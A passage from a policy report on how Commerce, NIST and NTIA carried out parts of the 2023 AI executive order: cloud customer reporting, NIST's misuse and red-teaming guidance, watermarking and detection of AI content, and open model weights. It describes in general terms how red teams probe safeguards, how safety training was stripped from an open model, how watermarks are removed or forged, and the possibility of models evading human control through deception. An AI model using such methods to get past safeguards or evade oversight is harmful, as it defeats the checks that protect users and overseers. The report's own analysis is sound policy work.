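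The objection about emergencies is the weaker one, because the information provision covers studies of industry in ordinary times, and the bureau has long used it to survey sectors that matter to defence. But the AI proposal differed from those surveys in ways that support the critics. By the bureau's own account, most of the surveys cover matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and some include a few non-standard questions. The AI proposal focused on non-standard questions and had no end date, whereas a study normally finishes.

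On balance, the government had a strong case for the January survey, at least for the questions about who was building what, but a weaker one for open-ended quarterly reports on matters like whether a model could copy itself. The argument about preparing for enemies covers such questions, but it would also cover nearly anything else. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute before the revocation made it largely moot.

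The power itself did not depend on Biden's order, so a later administration could send AI companies another survey under the same act.

### The proposal for cloud companies

The quarterly reporting proposal did not cover a foreign developer with no presence in the United States, even if it trained its models on rented American computers. Commerce had proposed to cover this case eight months earlier, on 29 January 2024.

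Most of that proposal carried out an earlier order about foreign cloud customers, not AI. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump had ordered Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. Commerce asked for early comments that September and received 21. It sent a draft to the White House for review in August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Biden's order came ten weeks later, so Commerce presumably added the AI provisions during the review. Starting from an existing draft may explain how it produced such a long proposal within the order's 90 days.

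The rules applied to "infrastructure as a service", which means computing power, storage or networks that customers rent and run their own software on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers would also verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They could design their own checks, but would need a plan for customers who failed them, such as refusing or closing the account.

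American resellers of cloud services had to follow the same rules, and providers had to make sure foreign resellers ran similar checks. A provider could apply for an exemption if it followed good security practices against abuse. Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign customers or customers from countries where many people misused American cloud services.

Under the AI provisions, a provider would also report to Commerce when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could let that customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report had to at least identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers had to report such deals to their American provider, which would forward the reports to Commerce.

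Commerce's proposed definition of such a model contained no number. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them, and wrote that they might include a compute threshold. Until it published them, the order set the conditions at more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

A cloud company would probably struggle to judge a customer's model by its abilities, because it normally cannot see what the customer is training. It can see only how many chips the customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the computation. The proposal partly addressed this lack of information by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a company could not protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

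Business groups objected mainly to the identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, burdensome for small firms and ineffective against large-scale abuse, and asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. Some commenters in 2021 had similarly argued that capable hackers would get around the checks.

This objection is a good one for ordinary hacking, where an attacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, but it is less convincing for AI training. At the speeds used above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A customer on that scale cannot sign up with a stolen credit card but could still hide behind a shell company, so the rules on ownership mattered more here than the rules on names and addresses.

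Commerce also used a different legal basis for this proposal than for the developer reports. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the national emergency over cyberattacks that Trump's 2021 order had invoked, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act did not affect the proposal.

### What happened to both proposals

Commerce seems not to have finalized or publicly withdrawn either proposal. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies kept by researchers at Georgetown University, lists both as unfinished in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (November 2024) and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (March 2025). As of May 2026, the blog Chemical Facility Security News had reported no White House review of the cloud rule after January 2024, though it had covered each earlier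 stage. This is weak evidence, since the blog may have missed a later review. Neither proposal places any duty on companies, whatever its formal status.

The revocation of Biden's order removed the instructions to require the quarterly reports (section 4.2(a)) and the cloud companies' reports on AI training (section 4.2(c)). The cloud rule's basic identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so Commerce could still finish that part of the rule.

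Both proposals are easy to confuse with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a chip export rule that the same bureau published on 15 January 2025. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of some model weights, and used the same figure of 10^26 operations for the weights. Unlike the proposals, it was binding. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it was still legally in effect a year later, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the bureau withdrew a draft that would have rescinded parts of the export rule.

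The bureau addressed rented computing again in November 2026, through export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For these customers, the rule is stricter than the 2024 cloud proposal because it requires a licence rather than a report. It does not replace the wider plan for reports on any foreign customer who trains a large model.

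## What guidance did NIST write on generative AI and model misuse?

Section 4.1(a) of the order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write three guides for AI developers. NIST finished two on time, one cataloguing the risks of generative AI and the other advising developers on how to build AI models securely. The third was meant to help developers red-team their models, but NIST had only a draft by the deadline. It published a second draft five days before the order was revoked and appears never to have issued a final version. All three are voluntary.

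### The generative AI profile

In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation "governs" by setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what. It "maps" by working out where a system will be used and what could go wrong, "measures" by testing for those problems, and "manages" by deciding what to do about them.

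The order asked for a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered AI 600-1, has the same main title as the framework it adapts. NIST describes 12 risks in it and suggests one way to group them:

- **Malfunctions:** false statements, dangerous or violent recommendations, biased or overly uniform output, and faults inherited from other companies' data or models.
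- **Misuse and poor use by people:** help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disinformation, abusive sexual images, and excessive trust in or emotional attachment to a system.
- **Effects on society:** environmental costs and copying of protected works.

The twelfth risk, loss of privacy, belongs to all three groups. NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, it cited research in which chatbots gave people planning attacks little help beyond what a search engine offers. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

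Most of the profile is tables listing 212 suggested actions. Each action has a code, a short instruction and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, the part of the framework about showing that a system is valid and reliable. It is tagged "Confabulation" and recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release.

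NIST uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, when a model confidently presents something false. It attributes the problem to the way language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, which often produces a true sentence but can produce a false one. In one of NIST's examples, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

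A hospital worried about this would find 18 actions with the tag. Before approving a system, it would set a minimum standard of performance and test the system in realistic conditions rather than rely on a few anecdotes. A model that passes a medical licensing exam may still summarise records badly. After launch, the hospital would keep checking for errors, record near misses, and retrain or retire a model that fell outside its limits.

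This advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the hospital. NIST does not suggest what error rate to accept or how many summaries to check. The tags are also an unreliable way to find relevant actions. A hospital that looked up "Confabulation" would miss two of the most relevant, comparing output with known facts and fact-checking what a system generates, because both are tagged only "Information Integrity".

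The coverage is also uneven. NIST drew the actions mainly from a public working group that considered four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from). About a third of the actions are tagged "Information Integrity", and many of those are about provenance. Only four are tagged for environmental impacts.

### The secure-development profile

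The second guide, SP 800-218A, supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which gives general advice on writing software with fewer security flaws. AI developers need extra advice because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and weights as well as its code. An attacker can change how a model behaves by adding harmful examples to the training data, without changing the code.

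NIST therefore recommended that developers check training data for tampering before using it, and protect data and model weights from theft and alteration. It wrote the guide for companies that develop models, companies that build them into products, and organisations that buy those products. The guide covers developing AI systems but not running them after release. It is probably the easiest of the three to follow, because a software company can add the new tasks to its existing security routines.

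### The guidance on misuse

The third guide, AI 800-1, came from the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It covers people deliberately using dual-use foundation models to cause harm, for instance by developing weapons, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of children. The fullest version is the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which sets out seven objectives and 20 practices for meeting them:

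1. **Identify the risks.** Before training, a developer looks at similar models already in use to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It then describes who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps the model could make easier.
2. **Plan.** The developer matches each worrying ability to safeguards and budgets the time and staff to build them.
3. **Protect the model.** If theft would be dangerous, the developer secures the weights against outsiders and its own employees.
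4. **Measure.** The developer tests the model's abilities and has a red team attack its safeguards.
5. **Reduce the risks before release.** The developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides how to release the model.
6. **Monitor.** After release, the developer watches for misuse, prepares responses, and protects and rewards outsiders who report flaws.
7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes regular reports and shares information about incidents.

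For example, a developer might expect its next model to be good at finding flaws in software. NIST suggests treating a criminal group and a national government as separate threats, because they would use this ability differently. The developer would estimate how much the model would add to the hacking tools each already has. It could start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive and realistic ones only if the results were worrying or unclear.

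NIST recommends giving red teams a precise goal, incentives to achieve it and a measure of success. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. The developer should consider waiving terms of service that might get testers into legal trouble, and testing with different levels of access, from an ordinary user's account to possession of the weights.

Some tasks are too dangerous for a red team to attempt. It cannot build a chemical weapon to find out whether a model would help, so it has to use a safer substitute. NIST advises that the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task. If a capable team fails at the substitute, an attacker is then likely to fail at the real task, whereas failure at a harder substitute would prove little.

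Even then, the conclusion depends on the team having resources similar to the attacker's. A team with two weeks may miss something that a patient attacker would find in six months. To compensate, NIST suggests making the team's task easier by giving it more access or dividing the work into smaller pieces. It also suggests that developers leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning new techniques after release.

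### What changed between the drafts

NIST had published the first draft, also called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on the July deadline. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on it, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's 15 January 2025 announcement of the second draft.

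The announcement lists five main changes. NIST added an appendix on how to test models and two long ones that apply the guidance to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It adapted the advice for developers who release their models' weights, and it added suggestions for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores.

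The announcement does not mention that NIST also softened much of its advice to developers. The table compares the two drafts on five points.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each threat | Match abilities to safeguards, taking the organisation's risk tolerance into account |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Choose people able to succeed, with independence as one factor |
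| Release | Release only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | If the risk cannot be adequately managed, decide whether to change or delay the release |
| Theft | Compare the risk with the organisation's tolerance before developing a more capable model | No separate practice, but still advises halting development if the risk of theft rises |
| Sharing information | Share with independent parties who can make failings public | Share with other developers and businesses to advance the science |

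The second draft is longer and more useful on how to test a model, but less strict about what to do with the results. An appendix still lists stopping development as an option.

Dropping the thresholds also made outside scrutiny harder. The first draft left companies to choose their own thresholds but listed them among the documents a company could share. Outsiders could then have checked whether the company had kept to them.

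### Did a draft meet the order's demand?

The order required NIST to "establish" guidelines that would enable developers to carry out red-team tests. This work had to include "coordinating or developing guidelines" on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. A draft arguably meets the second requirement, since NIST was developing guidelines. It is harder to argue that NIST had established guidelines that were still open for comment.

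The White House nevertheless counted the task as complete. NIST had published some final advice on red-teaming by the deadline, in an appendix to the generative AI profile. The appendix covers when to use members of the public, experts or a mix of both as testers, but gives far less detail on how to run a test.

That day NIST also released Dioptra, a free software package for testing AI systems against attacks, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST, the Energy Department and others shared the related task of making test environments available, and Dioptra helped with it.

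The misuse guidance was also narrower than the order's request. The order defines red-teaming to include looking for discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour, but AI 800-1's practice on red teams covers only whether people can get around safeguards. NIST expressly left out accidental harm. So although the definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control through deception, the guidance gives developers no method for testing whether a model might do so without being asked.

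NIST's guidance was available only as a draft, which could have caused trouble for the Commerce Department's reporting scheme. The order listed four dangers to report on, but the list applied only until NIST's guidance existed, so a company could reasonably have wondered whether to follow the list or the draft.

NIST partly met the requirement. By the deadline it had given developers a usable method for one important kind of test, but it had not finalized the method or covered the other kinds of test.

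### Too heavy or too light?

One weakness of all three guides is that companies can ignore them. NIST could not have done much about this, because it is not a regulator and the order asked it only for guidelines. Voluntary guidance can still become legally binding if a law or a customer's contract requires companies to follow it.

The length of the generative AI profile is a more practical problem. A small company may not have anyone free to read 212 suggested actions, let alone carry them out. NIST says many of them will not apply to a given organisation. It had already cut the list from more than 400 actions in its April 2024 draft.

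The main difficulty with the misuse guidance is measurement. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) argued that nobody could yet measure misuse risk reliably, and asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. SIIA also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike.

NIST accepted much of this. In the second draft, it acknowledged that the state of the science might make some objectives hard to achieve fully, and that practices could vary with a developer's size and resources. It did not adopt the label, which seems reasonable for red-teaming, since developers can follow the instructions even if they cannot turn the results into a precise probability of harm. SIIA's point is more persuasive when applied to the advice to estimate the likelihood of each threat before a model exists.

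Developers of open models were instead concerned that advice to monitor users and withdraw access suited models run as online services much better than models anyone can download. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot watch how people use them or take them back. NIST recognised this in the first draft, but its main suggestion was to learn from misuse when planning the next model. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, sent detailed comments and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

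The emphasis on marginal risk helps developers of open models because it stops critics from blaming a model for information that anyone can find online. But marginal risk depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model with the one released just before it, every increase may look small even when the total over several years is large. NIST tells developers to take existing models into account, but it does not give them a fixed baseline that would prevent this.

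Other commenters wanted NIST to cover more. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, asked NIST to address systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one could spread to the rest. The main text of the second draft does not discuss such systems. The comments also asked for a way to report incidents after release. NIST had already recommended sharing reports with incident databases, and it kept that advice but did not create its own reporting system.

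The second draft's softer wording is open to the opposite criticism, that it sets too low a standard for developers whose models have the most dangerous abilities. A company could follow most of the practices, find a serious risk and still release the model if it judged the risk tolerable. The best defence is that the measurements were too poor for NIST to set a sound limit for the whole industry, but that is a weaker reason for NIST to stop asking each company to set its own limits.

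In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy praised the new advice for other businesses in the supply chain and welcomed several changes that matched its earlier suggestions, though some others concerned about safety saw the draft as a retreat.

### Who uses the guidance

Texas has made the clearest legal use of any of the three. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Following the profile is still voluntary in Texas.

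The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) offers some evidence of industry interest as well. It matches parts of the profile to a widely available set of security and privacy controls, so a company that already uses those controls can see which parts of NIST's advice they cover. The mapping does not show how many companies have used it this way or whether their AI systems became safer.

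The influence of the misuse guidance is even harder to judge, because NIST borrowed from the companies it was advising. Its first draft cited safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as sources for its advice on listing threats. A developer that follows this advice today may have been doing so before NIST published it.

### Where the documents stand in 2026

Revoking the order did not withdraw any of NIST's publications. The generative AI profile and the secure-development profile remain final documents, and the Secure Controls Framework still used the July 2024 text of the generative AI profile in March 2026.

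The profile may be revised, because in July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the underlying framework. The plan did not name the generative AI profile, but the profile covers these subjects at greater length than the framework does, and lists disinformation, bias and environmental impacts among the risks. The Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, so a revision would also change what companies there must do to use the defence.

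The misuse guidance appears to have stalled. NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, nearly two months after the change of president, but no final version seems to have followed. A March 2026 update to Werner's news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guidance a draft and described the project as active as of August 2025.

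NIST has continued to write about AI security. In November 2026 it released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on AI agents. The draft refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for it (NIST, 2026), and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft may help developers protect their systems from attackers, but it does not replace the unfinished advice on deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

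## What came of the plan to label and detect AI-generated content?

The plan stopped about halfway. Biden wanted the government to find out how to label and detect AI-generated content, and then to mark its own photos, videos and statements so that people could recognise fakes. Commerce reported on the available techniques, and NIST published a long survey of them. But OMB seems not to have told agencies to use any of them before Trump revoked the order, five months before the last possible deadline for doing so.

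### The four steps

Section 4.5 set out four steps. The deadlines for two of them depended on when the previous step was finished, so the table uses the latest possible dates, as Stanford HAI calculated them.

| Step | Responsible | Due by | Position at the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on techniques, for OMB and the national security adviser | Commerce | 26 June 2024 | Submitted but not published |
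| Guidance on existing tools and practices | Commerce | 23 December 2024 | Arguably met by NIST's public report |
| Instructions to agencies on labelling and authenticating official content | OMB | 21 June 2025 | Apparently not issued |
| Consider amending federal purchasing rules | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | No date | No amendment apparent |

Only OMB's instructions and the purchasing rules could have changed what the public saw. The purchasing step was weak because the council only had to "consider" an amendment.

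The report that Commerce owed the White House was separate from the one that NIST published. NIST explained on its web page about the task, *Synthetic Content* (2023), that its public draft would "inform" a separate report by the Secretary of Commerce. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) also listed submitting a report and publishing one as different tasks. A White House spokesperson quoted in Axios' *White House hits latest AI EO deadlines* (2024) said that Commerce submitted the private report on time. ML Strategies (2024), a consultancy, noted that the report was still not public in July.

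The law firm Covington & Burling, in *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024), treated NIST's public report as the one that section 4.5(a) required. That reading would make Commerce 147 days late, and it does not fit NIST's own account.

It is less clear whether the public report counts as the guidance due in December. NIST released it on 20 November and called it a "guidance report" in a 2024 fact sheet on a new international network of AI safety institutes, but did not claim that it met the requirement. The report covers the subjects the order listed, but it mostly surveys what each technique can do, and NIST seldom recommends one over another. If it does count, OMB's 180-day deadline would have fallen on 19 May 2025, 119 days after Trump revoked the order.

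### From draft to final report

NIST published a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final version, numbered AI 100-4, came out later that year.

NIST narrowed the subject by dropping proof of ownership, which the draft had listed as a purpose of these techniques, and copyright, which it had listed as a problem. NIST also added a warning that researchers had not fully tested many of the techniques and that most might be years away from wide use on mobile devices.

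In *PAI Comments to NIST Report on Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), Partnership on AI asked for a separate discussion of cryptographically signed metadata, and the final version of the report has one. NIST also added a section on how people react to labels.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when and where someone took a photo. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so it proves little. A digital signature makes it more trustworthy. The signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the photo and its metadata, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed a pixel or a date since the signing, the check fails.

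The best-known standard comes from C2PA, an industry-led group. The standard covers images, audio and video, and can record a file's editing history as well as its origin. Adobe uses it in Firefly, its image generator.

Signed metadata would suit official content fairly well, because an agency could sign a video and viewers could confirm that it had. The main weakness is that metadata often gets lost, so a missing signature is weak evidence that content is fake. Many social media platforms strip at least some metadata from uploads, partly to protect privacy, and it is also lost when people copy and paste text.

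A valid signature can also mislead, because it shows only that the signer vouched for the metadata, which may be false. A camera might sign a photo that its built-in AI has altered, and someone with a stolen key could sign anything. Metadata can also put honest users at risk by revealing where a photographer was. NIST warned that in extreme cases such leaks could enable human rights abuses.

### Watermarks

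A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Some watermarks are visible, like the logos on stock photos, while others are detectable only with software.

The simplest hidden watermark for images changes the last binary digit of some pixel values. A pixel might go from 200 to 201, which nobody would notice, but compressing or cropping the picture can destroy the mark. Sturdier methods spread a pattern across the whole image or build it into the random noise that many image generators start from.

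Text has less room for a hidden watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one scheme, software uses the preceding words to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. A detector repeats the sorting and counts the green tokens.

Suppose half of all tokens are green. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones by chance, give or take seven. If a text has 140, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But in a text of 20 tokens, the same share is 14, and a person would use at least that many about 6% of the time. This is why short texts are hard to check.

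Paraphrasing weakens the signal by replacing green tokens. In research that NIST cited, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words. In more practical tests, paraphrasing made only a slight difference to detection in texts longer than about 400 words. The scheme also fails when a question has only one sensible answer, because the model can't vary its wording to create a pattern.

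Image watermarks have similar problems. Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then using AI to clean it up can remove any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. The proof does not cover watermarks built in from the start of generation, but researchers have removed some of those too when they had enough access to the detector or enough watermarked images.

Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one study, they produced text that detectors attributed to someone else's watermarked model 80% of the time. Developers could make forgery harder by keeping their detectors private, but users would then have to trust each developer and check content with each one separately. Publishing a detector makes checking easier, but it also lets forgers test their forgeries.

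The biggest gap is probably that people can avoid adding the watermark. The software that adds it is usually separate from the model, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch it off without any retraining. People who want to deceive others have the most reason to do this.

### Detection without a mark

If content carries no mark, a detector has to look for traces AI leaves, such as mismatched reflections, odd patterns in the pixels or unusually predictable wording. The detection results NIST collected vary widely.

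| Content | Reported accuracy | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50% to 62%, and 61% to 70% | Papers from 2022 and 2023 that tested detectors on unfamiliar generators |
| Video | 62% to 99% | A 2023 survey |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% | Various studies, as of September 2024 |

The image results are poor, since guessing would be right half the time on an even mix of real and synthetic pictures. They also come from the more realistic kind of test, because someone checking a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator made it.

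Several studies found that text detectors did little better than chance on short passages. On passages of about 750 words, a detector scored an AI text higher than a human one about 90% of the time, and the best detectors still did so about 80% of the time or more after paraphrasing. Detectors also wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than native speakers.

False alarms matter more than these averages suggest. NIST asked whether it would be enough for a detector to catch 80% of synthetic content while wrongly flagging 1% of human work. If a university checked 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, that detector would catch 400 of the 500 but also flag 95 essays written by students, so almost one in five flagged essays would be a false alarm.

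People are not a dependable backup for detection tools. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly sorted between 61% and 100% of answers as human or AI-written, depending on the language and subject. But another 2023 study found that people did no better than chance with text, and a 2024 study found much the same for images, audio and video.

Generators have improved greatly since these tests, so the exact figures are out of date, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) is still cautious about detectors, giving them a "complementary role".

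### How people read the labels

Even accurate information about a file's history has to be in a form people understand. In research that NIST cited, this information made people trust manipulated media less, as intended. But when a label said the information was incomplete or falsified, people also trusted honest media less than if they had seen no label. NIST concluded that flawed information could be worse than none if this effect proved widespread.

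This is a good reason to test labels before putting them on every official photo, but a weaker reason not to sign the files, since agencies can sign them without showing viewers anything new.

### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

The order also covered ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Labels do little to help victims of these images, who can suffer even if everyone knows the images are fake, so NIST focused on preventing people from making and spreading them.

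Developers can filter a model's training data, users' requests and the finished images. Each filter misses some harmful material and blocks some harmless content. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of images, tried to remove sexual and harmful content, but researchers later found images of real child sexual abuse in it. Even a model trained without such images may produce them by combining harmless pictures of children with what it has learned from adult sexual content. Software usually cannot tell whether an adult shown in an image consented.

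Once someone has identified an abusive image, platforms can share its hash and block further copies. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a "perceptual" hash still matches after small edits. However, a perceptual hash sometimes matches the wrong image, and in some cases AI can reconstruct a picture from it. The final version of AI 100-4 mistakenly states that hashing "will prevent all harms"; the rest of the sentence makes clear that NIST left out a "not".

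A developer who tests whether a model can make child abuse images may break the law by creating one. NIST noted that companies had no immunity for such tests. Developers might instead test the relevant abilities separately and infer the risk, but researchers do not yet know how reliable that approach is.

AI watermarks could even do harm here, because offenders might add one to a real photo to make investigators less likely to look for the child.

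### NIST's detection challenge

On the day it published the draft, NIST launched NIST GenAI, a programme to test generative models and systems that detect their output. It was to cover text, images and video, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST announces new initiative to create systems that can detect AI-generated content* (2024). Section 4.5 did not require the programme, and Stanford HAI counted it towards a different requirement, to create benchmarks for AI capabilities.

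A shared test was sensible because detection researchers tend to choose their own data, which makes their results hard to compare. It came too late to help much with AI 100-4, whose figures for images and video come from outside studies published before the challenge began. In October 2024 the White House listed the launch as an achievement but gave no results.

Alongside the final report, NIST also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content. The American share, $3.8 million from the aid agency USAID, was for AI work in partner countries more generally. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID two months later.

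### Official content after the revocation

In its October 2024 statement, the White House wrote that agencies "are working to use these tools" to show that government communications are authentic, but it did not name an agency that had started doing so.

The Government Publishing Office, which belongs to the legislative branch, was digitally signing PDFs of new laws years before the order. In January 2025 the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published advice on using C2PA's signed metadata. Neither replaces OMB's instructions, which would have applied across the executive branch and to photos and videos as well as documents.

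Later federal action dealt with particular harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act gives victims a remedy that AI 100-4 could not, but it does not require anyone to label or watermark AI content. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning its work on evaluating deepfakes into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic evidence. That would help courts decide whether a recording is real, a narrower task than helping the public recognise a genuine government video.

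## What did Commerce conclude about openly released model weights?

Commerce advised against restricting openly released model weights for the time being. In July 2024 its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) told the president there was too little evidence either to justify limits on publishing weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Commerce has since done some of the monitoring, but no agency seems to have decided what would trigger action.

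### The question in section 4.6

Section 4.6 of the order told Commerce to consult the public, report on the benefits and risks of dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available, and recommend a policy.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (30 July 2024), NTIA described three consequences of publishing weights. First, anyone can adapt the model by training it further on new data, which costs far less than building one. Second, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. Third, people can run it on their own computers, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company.

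All three also help people with bad intentions. For example, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without making it less capable. Users can also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, but the developers of those models can filter requests and block accounts.

### The consultation

NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, allowed 30 days and received 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives a total of 362, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The comments came from AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as business groups, civil liberties organisations and academics. NTIA also held two public events.

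Databricks, a data and AI company, argued that developers should be free to publish even the most capable models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did not want export controls on weights yet, but wanted the government to have them ready. It cited Evo, an AI model trained on DNA. Within a month of Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. A developer who leaves dangerous material out of the training data therefore cannot be sure that others won't train the model on it later.

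### The test of marginal risk

Most commenters agreed that NTIA should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out a way to analyse it in six steps. For phishing emails, an analyst would:

1. specify who is attacking whom, and how
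2. estimate how much phishing there would be without open models
3. look at existing defences, such as spam filters
4. find evidence that open models make the attacks worse
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

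NTIA used a stricter test with three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater with dual-use foundation models than with other technology, including smaller AI models. And future releases had to add to the risk from weights already in circulation, because a restriction can do little about existing weights.

The third condition makes sense for deciding on restrictions, but like NIST's advice on misuse, it can miss a large risk that builds up in small steps. NTIA partly recognised this, writing that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

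### What NTIA found

| Subject | NTIA's assessment in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | No existing model, open or closed, helped more than information on the internet; future models might |
| Cyberattacks | Added risk unclear, and perhaps greatest for phishing |
| Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults | Open models had increased the risk compared with closed models and older tools |
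| Political deepfakes and disinformation | Mixed evidence, partly because closed models can produce the same content |
| Use by foreign militaries and intelligence services | Plausible, but of unknown size |
| Safety research and auditing | More outsiders can examine models and find flaws |
| Competition | More competition among products built on AI models, but little effect on who can train the largest ones |

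NTIA's firmest finding of harm was about sexual images, but it does not fit the agency's own test. The images came mostly from small models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the main ones, has 860 million parameters, while the order defines dual-use foundation models as having at least tens of billions. Under NTIA's second condition, a harm that small models cause just as easily does not count as marginal. Restrictions on dual-use models also would not have stopped the images.

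NTIA said almost nothing about models evading human control. It considered AI agents too primitive at the time for a meaningful discussion.

### Three options

NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict open weights, for instance by requiring licences or making developers widen access in stages. It could monitor the risks and build its ability to respond. The third option was to leave developers alone or promote openness through subsidies and government purchasing.

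Restrictions on publishing weights might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival governments. But they would also hinder safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. They might also face a constitutional challenge, since some commenters argued that publishing weights is protected speech. That question was still unsettled in October 2026, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

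Leaving developers alone would burden them least, but the government would learn little about new dangers. NTIA therefore chose monitoring and some support for openness, such as shared computing for researchers. It added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed to judge whether one was justified.

### How the monitoring would have worked

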